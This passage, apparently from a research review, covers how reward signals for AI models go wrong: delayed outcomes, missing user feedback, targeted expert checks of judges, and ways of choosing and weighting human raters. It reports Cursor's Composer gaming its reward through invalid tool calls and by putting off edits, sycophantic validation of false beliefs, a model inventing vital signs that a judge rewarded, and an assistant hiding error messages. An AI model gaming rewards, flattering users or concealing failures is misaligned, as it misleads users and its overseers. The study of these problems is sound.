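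Luck makes individual outcomes still less informative. Suppose good career advice raises a person's chance of success from 50% to 60%. Success is then only 1.2 times as likely after good advice as after bad. A developer would need about 385 outcomes for each kind of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few answers will have that many comparable users, so the developer would have to train a reward model on outcomes pooled from different people and problems.

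Long conversations add another difficulty, because a later rating may depend on many answers. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave British participants a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about health, careers or relationships. In this trial of 2,302 people, 75% of those who had the discussion later said they had followed its advice, but the discussion did not improve their well-being. General well-being is a sensible measure for judging such a service, but it is far too broad to show which sentence of advice was wrong.

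### How long should a developer wait?

Liang and colleagues also work out how much a rater can miss by judging too early. Suppose each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before it, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If raters see N steps after the conversation, the measured difference between two answers can be wrong by up to

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

When γ is 0.9, the limit is 9 out of a possible total of 10 for an immediate rating. It falls to about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. Waiting longer therefore gives a better comparison, provided the rater sees what actually happened.

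Waiting for the outcome also makes the labels stale, because the assistant may have changed by the time they arrive. The coding tool Cursor deals with this by using outcomes that arrive quickly. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses to Cursor's Composer model into rewards, usually within an hour of a suggested edit. The team can release a newly trained version about every five hours, so most of the data comes from the model they are about to update. In a comparison with real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

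An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of correctness than a thumbs-up given before the code has run. It still isn't ground truth, because a bug can go unnoticed for months.

### When the follow-up is missing

Cursor's experience also shows what can happen when developers ignore cases without an outcome. At first, the team discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid requests as failures and the second by changing the reward.

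A chat assistant could face a similar incentive. If only users who return can lower its reward, it receives no penalty for an answer that makes disappointed users leave quietly.

Users often give no useful follow-up. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), several people said they simply reworded their request when an answer was poor. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and only 37.1% completed a second survey about a year later.

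Low response rates do the most harm when they depend on the outcome. Suppose 1,000 users follow bad advice, and 600 come out fine while 400 regret it. If 30% of the 600 reply to a survey but only 10% of the 400 do, the developer receives 180 favourable replies and 40 unfavourable ones. The advice appears to have satisfied 82% of users instead of 60%. Giving more weight to the unhappy replies would correct this, but only if the developer could estimate how many unhappy users had not replied.

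### Do users regret bad advice?

Anthropic has looked for signs of regret in real conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgements or take over their personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 of 1.5 million conversations, most often through sycophantic validation.

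To see how users felt about such exchanges, the researchers examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, but those in which users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement got a lower share. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then written that they regretted it instantly or that "it wasn't me".

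This looks like the reversal in the shopping study, but the evidence is weaker. The researchers compared different conversations and didn't follow the same users from one rating to the next. They also identified conversations in which someone had acted partly by looking for expressions of regret, so low ratings are partly to be expected. Anthropic cautions that people who leave ratings may not be typical users.

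The exception matters most for falsehoods that users like to hear. When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share of thumbs-up ratings stayed above average. Some of these users had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, yet most expressed continued belief rather than regret. They had experienced the consequences without concluding that the assistant had misled them.

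Regret works as a measure only when people recognise the mistake and report it. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who felt regret but never returned to that chat. They say their counts of actual harm are probably a lower bound.

Even repeated ratings over several weeks may not reveal a downside. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment in which people discussed personal problems with an assistant 12 times. People with a sycophantic assistant consistently found the conversations more helpful than people with a neutral one did, but they also reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

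An individual could not be expected to notice a difference of 0.19 points or attribute it to a chatbot. The researchers found it because they randomly assigned people to assistants and compared the groups. Developers could do the same with two versions of a model and use the later results to decide which to release, though this would evaluate the whole model rather than particular answers.

Sharma and colleagues suggest training on long-term outcomes and having assistants check in with users periodically. Check-ins would recover some of the missing information about outcomes, but a user who still believes a false answer would probably approve of it again. Catching those cases requires someone who already knows the right answer. Experts can check only a small share of answers, so developers must choose which ones to send them.

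## Which answers should get the scarce expert checks?

A developer who can't afford an expert check on every answer usually has a cheap judge score them all, either a reward model or a language model with a written scoring guide (a rubric). Experts then check a few of the answers, and the developer uses any disagreements between the experts and the judge to correct the judge before training on its scores. How well this works depends heavily on which answers the experts check.

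### What a sample of ordinary answers misses

Experts who check a random sample of the model's current answers can miss rare errors that training will make common. Suppose the model endorses antibiotics for flu in only 2% of its answers, and the judge wrongly scores those answers 1.5 points above the corrections. An expert who checks 50 answers will see one endorsement on average, and about 36% of the time will see none, so the judge will look nearly perfect. But with β at 4, training on that 1.5-point lead multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 403, raising the rate from 2% to 89%.

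In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) work out how many checks such errors require. They assume that the judge equally overrates K different bad answers, which together make up a share ε of the model's output, and that each check corrects the judge on only one answer. Finding all the bad answers then takes on the order of K log K checks, even when the answers to check are chosen as well as possible. Checking a sample of the model's ordinary answers takes about 1/ε times as many, or 50 times as many when ε is 2%.

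### Envelope sampling

Their alternative, *envelope sampling*, gives experts the kind of answers that training on the judge's mistakes would produce:

1. Train a copy of the model against the uncorrected judge, so that it learns to write what the judge overrates.
2. Draw answers from this copy, keeping a larger share of the ones it rarely writes.
3. Have experts score the answers that remain.
4. Correct the judge, for instance by rewriting its rubric to remove the disagreements.
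5. Set the copy aside and train the original model against the corrected judge.

The extra weight in step 2 matters because the copy may concentrate on the judge's worst mistake. If experts saw only that mistake, training against the corrected judge could shift to the next worst. The method therefore takes every reward close to the judge's and finds the highest probability each answer could reach after training on any of them. These maximum probabilities form the "envelope", and the method draws answers in proportion to them. A cap limits the extra weight because the checks would otherwise be spread almost evenly over an enormous number of texts that the copy hardly ever writes.

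The theory limits how much worse the final model can be than one trained directly on the experts' scores. If h is the expert's score and r the corrected judge's, then

$$\text{loss} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{2} \times C \times \mathrm{Var}(h - r).$$

The variance measures how much the corrected judge's remaining error varies across the kind of answers that experts checked. A constant error does no harm, because only differences in reward matter. C is the largest factor by which training could make any answer more common than it was in the checking sample. It is huge if experts rarely check an answer that training could make dominant. Envelope sampling minimizes its worst-case value.

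This guarantee assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the truth and stays close after correction. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify this. The method also treats the expert's score as the truth, so it wouldn't correct a misconception that the experts share.

### A judge that likes agreement

The researchers tested the method on trivia questions in which a user tentatively suggests a wrong answer. The model could give only two replies, the correct answer or the user's. Its prompt included a short text supporting the correct answer, so it chose wrongly 3.1% of the time. The judge was the same language model, instructed to reward replies that validate the user even when the user is wrong. With only two replies, the researchers could calculate the effect of training without running it. Optimising for this judge at β = 4 would raise the error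 rate to 37.7%.

They corrected the judge by replacing its score with the true one on every answer checked. There were 116 possible answers to check, two for each of the 58 questions whose correct answer they had confirmed. After 256 checks on answers drawn from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those checks were on correct answers. After the same number of checks on answers drawn from the envelope, it was 2.1%, lower than before training. Collecting all 116 labels took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

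These figures overstate the advantage of envelope sampling for someone planning a budget, because they count repeated draws of the same answer as separate checks, which no developer would pay for. With two known replies per question, a developer could have both checked, which would take 116 checks and reduce the error rate to 0.06%. The envelope picked the wrong reply half the time, so in this test it was equivalent to choosing between the two at random. The experiment is good evidence that checking ordinary answers fails, but much weaker evidence that envelope sampling can find unknown falsehoods among everything a model might write.

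Each correction also applied to only one question, so the number of checks needed grew with the number of questions. After 64 checks, about one per question, envelope sampling reduced the error rate from 37.7% to 20.3%. Under stronger optimisation pressure, at β = 8, the same number of checks reduced it from 90% to 47%.

### Invented vital signs

The researchers also tested the method on free text, with actual training. A small model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and another model, the judge, scored the notes for completeness. The judge gave credit for vital signs without checking that the doctor had mentioned them. In one transcript, the doctor says only that the vital signs look "completely normal", but the note lists a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other readings. The judge gave it full marks.

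Physician review was impractical at this scale, so the researchers used a stronger language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, instead. It scored eight notes, and another model rewrote the judge's rubric to fix the disagreements between the judge and GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers then trained the note-writing model for up to 128 updates and repeated the whole procedure three times.

When the eight notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after. When the eight came from the envelope, the share after training was 1.0%. The two rubrics explain the difference. In one of the three runs, even the rubric based on ordinary notes included a warning against inventing readings, but it generally capped the score for a false claim at 1 out of 2. The rubric based on envelope samples gave a set of invented readings 0.

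The size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% interval for the 19.8% figure runs from 4.7% to 42.2%, and 26 of the 38 bad notes came from one run. A single run of an earlier version with different models gave a similar contrast, 17.4% against 0.2%. Neither version involved a user with a false belief, so only the judge favored the invented readings. Eight checks were enough here because the new rubric applied to every later note, whereas each trivia correction covered one question.

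### Is it enough to check the trained copy?

A developer could skip the extra weighting and simply have experts check answers from the copy trained against the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues tried this too:

| Source of the checked answers | Trivia: error rate after 256 checks | Clinical notes with three or more invented vital signs, after 64 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.5% | 29 of 192 |
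| Copy trained against the judge | 4.8% | 1 of 192 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 4 of 192 |

Most of the benefit comes from simply looking at the copy's answers. The weighting added a little in the trivia test and nothing measurable in the clinical one, where 17 of the 24 notes each method chose were the same. It made a large difference only in a simulation with four bad answers that the judge overrated by very different amounts. In that simulation, the copy mostly produced the worst one. Checking the copy's answers left most of the loss, while 64 envelope checks removed nearly all of it.

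Agreeable falsehoods could well resemble that simulation. A judge might strongly overrate an answer that congratulates the user on taking antibiotics, and slightly overrate one that calls them "worth a try". However, rare answers take many draws to obtain when the weighting is strong. In the trivia settings, the simplest sampling procedure would have needed between about 10 and 13 billion draws for each answer it kept. The researchers have a faster procedure, but they have only shown that it works in settings where they can list every possible answer.

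Checking the copy's answers is close to what developers already do in iterated RLHF, where they collect new labels on the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model and train the model again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four such rounds with small models. The gap between the learned reward and the true one shrank with each round, but the gains faded after about three rounds, and some of the gap remained after the fourth. Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Restarting from the original model each round was most reliable, because models that had learned to exploit the reward were hard to repair.

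One extra round of this kind takes about as much work as envelope sampling, because both need a preliminary training run and a batch of labels. Later rounds can find mistakes that appear only after the first correction. But Wolf and colleagues used a larger reward model as the source of true preferences, so their new labels were right by definition, whereas human raters who share a misconception would only repeat it in new labels.

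### Checking where the judge is unsure

Other methods send people the answers whose automatic labels look doubtful. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues had a language model label every pair of answers and trained a reward model on those labels. They then looked for pairs where the reward model scored the preferred answer only slightly higher than the other, or even lower. People labelled many of these pairs, and the method automatically reversed the most contradictory labels. After several rounds, the dataset matched full human labelling with 6–7% of the human effort. *AURA* (2026) also chooses adaptively which verdicts people verify, and with a budget of about 3% it was competitive with methods that used 20%.

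Such savings are useful if the judge is unsure whenever it is wrong, but a judge that consistently favours agreement will be confident even when it is wrong. In RLTHF, people check fewer than 0.1% of the pairs in the confident region, mainly to confirm that the language model has broadly understood the task. The method also aims to match human preference rather than ground truth. One of its two datasets was HH-RLHF. When only one of two answers wrongly agreed with the user, that dataset's raters chose it about 58% of the time, so matching their labels perfectly would reproduce their lean towards agreement.

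Choosing pairs selectively can also bias the results when the judge is accurate on average. Suppose a judge overrates agreement on medical questions and underrates it equally on historical ones. The errors cancel over a balanced sample, but not if the developer collects mostly medical comparisons. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, estimate the judge's bias alongside the human preference and choose comparisons that help separate the two. On Chatbot Arena data, where the target was again what voters preferred, this reduced their measure of policy loss by 29.1% compared with a similar method that ignored the bias when choosing comparisons.

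### Random audits

Random checks are poor at finding rare errors, but they are the simplest way to estimate how common errors are. Suppose a judge approves 90% of 10,000 answers. Experts check 500 at random and approve 80% of them, while the judge approves 91% of the same 500. The judge's approval rate is therefore about 11 points too high, and the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 79%. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly uses a small human-labelled set to estimate how often a judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones.

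The estimate doesn't require a good judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a case in which all the judges failed on the same items, about 8% of the total, and its conclusions remained valid because people had checked a random sample. Better judges only reduced the number of human labels needed. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows how to calculate how many expert and automated ratings a study needs for a chosen chance of detecting an effect.

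Giving more checks to larger groups of answers also helps. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) grouped a model's answers by its stated confidence and used 200 human labels to estimate its overall accuracy. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points with this allocation and 4.56 when every group got the same number of checks.

A random audit can give an accurate average and still miss a rare, serious problem. Anthropic's classifiers found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations with Claude. At that rate, a random audit of 200 conversations would include no such case about 86% of the time. Envelope samples overrepresent errors. Half of them were wrong in the trivia test, although the model erred on 3.1% of questions, so their raw error rate doesn't show how often users meet a falsehood. A developer needs targeted checks to correct the judge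 and a separate random audit of the final model's answers to find out whether the correction worked.

### Correcting the labels that nobody checked

Expert labels can also reveal how far to trust the cheap ones. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, estimate two error rates for each answer: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad label, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. They estimate these by comparing the cheap labels with a small set of clean labels on similar answers. A label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, then becomes

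$$\hat r = \frac{r - \nu}{1 - \mu - \nu}.$$

Suppose raters mark a falsehood correct 60% of the time and a true answer correct 90% of the time, so ν is 0.6 and μ is 0.1. The correction then counts a "correct" label as 1.33 and an "incorrect" one as −2. The falsehood averages 0.6 × 1.33 − 0.4 × 2 = 0, and the true answer averages 0.9 × 1.33 − 0.1 × 2 = 1. The correction recovers the truth on average even though most raters marked the falsehood correct. It becomes unstable as the two approval rates approach each other. If raters accept 80% of falsehoods, an "incorrect" label counts as −8, so a few careless labels can outweigh the rest. If they accept 90%, the labels can't distinguish falsehoods from true answers, because raters accept both at the same rate.

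In tests on three datasets, Pan and colleagues kept 5% of the training labels clean and artificially corrupted the rest. On HelpSteer, a reward model trained on the corrupted labels predicted the clean ones worse than a constant guess (R² of −0.19), while the corrected version reached 0.34. Using one error rate for all answers gave 0.10. The difference matters for agreeable falsehoods because raters may be reliable on most answers but badly wrong on these. On a safety dataset, reinforcement learning with the corrected reward also produced safer models. But the clean labels were a reserved share of the data, and a random 5% might contain very few agreeable falsehoods to estimate ν from.

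A few expert labels can also help get better judgments from an LLM judge. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used 256 human labels to fit a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human choice from the judge's internal activity instead of its verdict. The probe beat both repeated voting and a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position. Small models trained on the probe's preference labels did better than those trained on the judge's verdicts in four of five comparisons and tied in the fifth. But a probe fitted to one kind of data does not reliably work on another, and training changes the kind of answers a model writes, so the labels used to fit the probe would need to cover answers from a model already trained against the judge.

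## Can choosing, training and weighting raters make their labels more accurate?

Even with targeted expert checks, most human labels come from ordinary raters. Rater calibration is meant to make those labels more accurate. A developer tests raters on questions with known answers, then trains them, selects the more accurate ones or gives their labels more weight. These methods can remove many careless errors. False claims that raters find agreeable are harder to remove, because even a careful rater may believe them.

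### Questions with known answers

The developer mixes questions with known answers into the ordinary work and scores each rater on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for such questions. The answer should be clear-cut, because a thoughtful rater may score no better than chance on a disputed question. The question should also look like the rest of the work, so that raters can't recognize it and try harder only on the test.

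In one experiment, 90 people recruited online each judged which of two answers was safer in nine cases. Two of the nine were test questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the test questions looked like all the others. Those who passed were right on 92.2% of the remaining seven questions, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. For the other half, the test questions told participants which answer to pick, and the gap was smaller (90.3% compared with 83.3%). Hidden tests therefore separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, though even the larger gap was less than one question in seven.

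Two test questions are too few to judge an individual rater. A rater who is right 60% of the time will answer both correctly 36% of the time, and one who is right 90% of the time will miss at least one 19% of the time. With 20 questions and a pass mark of 16, the weaker rater would pass about 5% of the time and the stronger one about 96%. Liu and colleagues recommend using between a few tens and a hundred questions. In their theory, raters paid for passing do just enough to pass, so adding questions improves monitoring more slowly than ordinary statistics would suggest.

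To find suitable questions with little effort, they pick the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest having experts filter the result. This is risky when the labels are meant to measure correctness, because a reward model that favours agreement may confidently prefer an agreeable but false answer, and raters who knew better would fail the test. The answer key has to come from another source, such as reference works or specialists.

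### Training raters and asking how sure they are

Developers can also use known-answer questions to teach raters, by showing them the right answer and the reason for it after each attempt. There is good evidence that training changes labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to compare stretches of behaviour in a simulated task by a particular measure, such as the total reward collected. These people's later choices fitted that measure significantly better than those of people who had not learned it. But training moves labels towards whatever standard the trainer teaches, so raters who learn that a good answer is a supportive one will agree with each other more without being right more often.

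*Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI judges, used an in-house team of human raters trained on its guidelines. The researchers removed anyone who repeatedly failed attention checks and had other people redo their work. On a random sample of 210 answers, the team's labels matched those of more experienced annotators 91% of the time on average. That is a good result for following guidelines, but it would overstate accuracy if both groups made the same mistakes.

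A cheaper approach is to ask raters how confident they are and trust the confident ones. This works only if confidence tracks accuracy: raters who say they are 80% sure should be right about 80% of the time. The developer can check this on the known-answer questions and shouldn't assume it. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), experts' average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong. The correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.056 for experts, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.095 for junior raters.

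Confidence is probably an even worse guide to accuracy on questions where misconceptions are common. A rater who has always believed that antibiotics cure flu may be sure of it, while one who vaguely remembers the difference between viruses and bacteria may hesitate. Keeping only confident labels would then keep the wrong one.

### Weighting votes by reliability

When several people judge the same answer, a developer can give more weight to those who are right more often. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong before anyone votes, and the raters make their mistakes independently. Bayes' rule then gives a rater with accuracy p a weight of

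$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and a rater who is right 60% of the time gets ln 1.5, or 0.41. If two 60% raters disagree with the 90% rater, they lose by 0.81 to 2.20, and the probability that the 90% rater is right is 80%. Six of the weaker raters would have to agree to outvote the 90% rater. If weights were proportional to accuracy instead, two would be enough, winning by 1.2 to 0.9. A rater who guesses gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for an answer counts against it.

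Known answers are often scarce, so developers may have to estimate reliability from the votes themselves. The standard method is the Dawid–Skene model, which two statisticians published in 1979:

1. Take the majority vote on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Compare each rater's votes with the provisional answers to estimate how often the rater makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every item.
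4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Recording each kind of mistake separately helps in judging correctness. Suppose a lenient rater marks 95% of right answers as correct, but also 60% of wrong ones. A "correct" label from this rater adds only ln(0.95/0.60), or 0.46, to the log-odds that the answer is right, while an "incorrect" label adds ln(0.40/0.05), or 2.08, to the log-odds that it is wrong. A single accuracy score would hide how much more informative this rater's rare "incorrect" labels are.

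*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared ways of combining raters' labels on a task with definite right answers. Dawid–Skene recovered the true label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote, whereas a weighted vote with one reliability score per rater barely beat the majority vote. Dawid–Skene's advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points when no raters were adversarial.

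The gains are less clear for preference data. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a version of Dawid–Skene to 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, then trained models on the estimated preferences, giving more weight to pairs that reliable annotators agreed on. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, this raised the win rate of a Llama model against an older version of GPT-4 from 43.7% to 46.6%. Just dropping the labels annotators felt least confident about raised it to 45.2%. But the win rate of a Qwen model trained the same way fell from 78.2% to 77.1%.

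The improvements may not have come from identifying reliable people. The method discarded 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary voting, so some of the benefit may come from removing ambiguous pairs. The method also helped in most tests on HelpSteer2, which has no annotator identities. Huang and colleagues instead treated everyone who gave the first listed score as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They argue that scores in different positions still differ systematically. The labels were about helpfulness, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models became more accurate.

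Few public preference datasets have several labels per comparison, so most labels can't be checked against other raters' votes. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead adjusts labels that contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the data. The method identified artificially flipped labels fairly precisely, but the paper's theory shows that no method can recover flipped labels on close comparisons when each has only one label. The method could also backfire on false responses that agree with the user. If most of the data favours agreement, a label that contradicts the pattern may come from the rater who spotted the mistake.

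### When most raters share the mistake

Voting helps only if raters are more likely to be right than wrong about the item. Suppose each of five independent raters has a 60% chance of accepting the false claim that antibiotics cure flu. A majority will accept it 68% of the time, so the vote is less accurate than a single rater. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

| Chance that one rater accepts the falsehood | Majority of 5 accepts it | Majority of 25 accepts it |
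|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Reliability weights would solve this if they measured each rater's accuracy on this kind of claim. A rater who accepts the falsehood 60% of the time is right 40% of the time, so their weight should be −0.41. But the same rater may be right about most other things, so a weight based on their overall accuracy would be positive.

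Estimating raters' reliability from their votes can make labels less accurate. For example, four raters and a pharmacist might judge 100 claims, ten of which are popular misconceptions. All five get 90% of the ordinary claims right, but the four raters accept every misconception and the pharmacist rejects them all. The pharmacist is therefore right on 91 claims and the others on 81 each. Dawid–Skene starts from the consensus, so it would estimate the four raters' accuracy at about 91% and the pharmacist's at about 81%, and give the pharmacist the lowest weight.

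Testing raters on questions with known answers fixes the problem if the test includes the right questions. These five people would score the same on ordinary claims, but on misconceptions the pharmacist would get every question right and the others would get none. The questions should resemble the cases that cause trouble in training, where a user states a false belief and the answer warmly agrees. They should also include users who are right, so that raters can't pass by rejecting every agreeable answer. If a developer used such a test to find raters who accept only 20% of these falsehoods, a majority of five would be wrong 5.8% of the time instead of 68%.

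That figure comes from a calculation, not an experiment. None of the calibration studies described here measured the effect on sycophancy. Liu and colleagues tested safety judgements, and Huang and colleagues trained on ratings of helpfulness. Researchers could test the effect directly by asking screened and unscreened raters to label the same pairs of endorsing and correcting answers, training a reward model on each group's labels, and comparing the share of prompts with a positive reward gap. Screening would still not change the labels of raters who know the truth but prefer the kinder answer.

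### Raters who contradict themselves

Calibration also assumes that raters' judgements are reasonably stable. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had scored the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases.

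Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This happened partly because the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average than the other half did, so their errors didn't cancel out. Age, politics and other personal traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers would have to measure it by repeating questions.

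These verdicts concern harm, for which the dataset had no reference answers, so the reversals don't show that the remaining labels were more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a reward model. Filtering wouldn't remove a firm misconception, because a rater who always believes that antibiotics cure flu is consistent.

Raters may not notice when someone changes their choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI answers and then explain why. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had chosen it. Participants did not report 91% of these 200 swaps, and many wrote reasons that fitted the substituted answer. One person had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The substituted answer described Lucifer as a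 planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information".

Psychologists call this choice blindness. The experiment is evidence against using written reasons to verify a label, since people can give plausible reasons for a choice they never made. It is weaker evidence that the original choices were arbitrary, because the page showed no second answer for comparison and people may trust a page that tells them what they chose.

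Wu also swapped labels at random in HH-RLHF to test how much label instability a reward model can tolerate. For a small model, the average gap between the rewards of winning and losing answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at 33%. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy on held-out pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so a routine check could easily miss that much noise. The rewards also depended more on answer length as the labels got noisier.

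Noisy labels are therefore worth cleaning up, but doing so can make sycophancy worse if raters prefer the wrong answer, because the labels then record that preference more accurately. Suppose attentive raters prefer an agreeable falsehood 60% of the time, and carelessness flips one label in five. The recorded split is then 56–44, and the falsehood's reward lead is 0.24. Removing the carelessness restores the 60–40 split and raises the lead to 0.41. If a model starts by endorsing the falsehood 20% of the time, training with β at 4 would raise that rate to 40% with the careless labels and to 56% with the cleaned ones.

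Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stress shifts raters' judgements. This stress could affect many raters at once, for instance if workers for the same contractor move between labelling disturbing content and ranking chatbot answers. Agreement between these raters then wouldn't show that their labels are accurate. The paper sets out five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but it doesn't test any of the predictions.

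### Experts and laypeople

Since test scores depend so much on subject knowledge, hiring experts might be the simplest option. Some recent results suggest that laypeople miss differences that experts consider important. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) looked at AI advice for people whose abusers use technology to monitor or harass them. Experts rated 22 of the responses as perfect. Lay participants rated how confident they would feel following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow, and neither rating differed significantly between those responses and the rest. Even for the chatbot with the lowest confidence ratings of the four, 72% felt at least somewhat confident.

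With so few perfect responses, the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants also weren't asked whether the advice was correct. Still, a user has to decide whether to follow the advice, and feeling confident about it did little to help participants identify the best responses. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did answer a question about facts, and they missed most of the errors in assertive answers.

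A developer who wants to use lay raters needs to know which mistakes they make. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) measured these mistakes in laypeople's judgements of AI replies to posts from people seeking emotional support. The researchers compared the majority lay verdict with the verdicts of two experts. They calculated sensitivity, the share of expert-confirmed problems that laypeople detected, and specificity, the share of replies the experts judged free of a problem that laypeople also judged free of it. A developer can use these rates to decide how much weight to give a lay majority on each kind of problem, and where to pay for an expert instead.

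Expertise in a field doesn't guarantee good judgement on every question within it. In the study of social science research, experts who said they were more familiar with a topic were no more likely to be right about it (correlation 0.013). A short test on the relevant misconceptions may therefore be a better way to select raters than requiring a degree, and it would also admit laypeople who know the answer.

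### Should people rate answers to their own prompts?

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when people label answers to their own prompts. If they are right, independent raters would help, but how much should depend on how common the user's false belief is among those raters. Suppose people who hold a false belief prefer an answer that endorses it over one that corrects it 80% of the time, and other people do so 30% of the time. Users who state the belief in their prompts would then choose the endorsing answer 80% of the time. If 30% of independent raters hold the belief, they would choose that answer 45% of the time, so the reward would favour the correction. If 90% hold it, they would choose the endorsing answer 75% of the time, and independent raters would help very little.

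Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture, and the differences between datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured can't show whether it is true. A proper test would have each prompt's author and independent raters rate the same answers under the same instructions, and would record who holds the belief.

By contrast, Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider users the best judges of answers to their own questions but worry that users may click carelessly. The platform can't detect this with known-answer questions because it doesn't control what users ask, so Cai and Li propose showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better. If careful raters prefer the better model on 70% of prompts, a user who picks it 60% of the time is behaving as if they judged carefully half the time and guessed the rest. The developer can then discard labels from users who seem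 inattentive.

This measures attention, and a preference for flattery could distort the measurement in either direction. A user who always rewards agreement will look highly attentive if the better model is also the more agreeable one, and careless if the weaker model is more agreeable. In the second case, the filter will remove their labels for the wrong reason.

The two views are easier to reconcile if prompt authors and independent raters answer different questions. The prompt author knows whether an answer addressed their problem and suited their circumstances. An independent rater, preferably one who has passed a test on similar claims, should judge whether the answer's factual claims are true.

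## What changes when raters are given evidence, critiques or opposing arguments?

Even a careful, well-chosen rater can't judge a claim without the relevant facts. Developers can help by giving raters sources, a critique or an opposing argument before they judge. Most experiments with these raters measure how accurate their judgements are. Few then train a model on those judgements, so we know more about how to get better labels than about how much those labels reduce sycophancy.

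### What the rater can't see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happened, a condition called *partial observability*. The rater has to guess the rest, so the learned reward depends on the guess:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s').$$

Here $s$ is what actually happened, $o(s)$ is the part the rater sees, $B$ is the rater's belief about what could have produced $o(s)$, and $G$ is how good each possibility would be. Training raises $G_{\text{obs}}$, how good the result looks, rather than $G$.

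In one example, an assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can try to install a second program. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off, but then failure subtracts 6, because the user would rather know about it.

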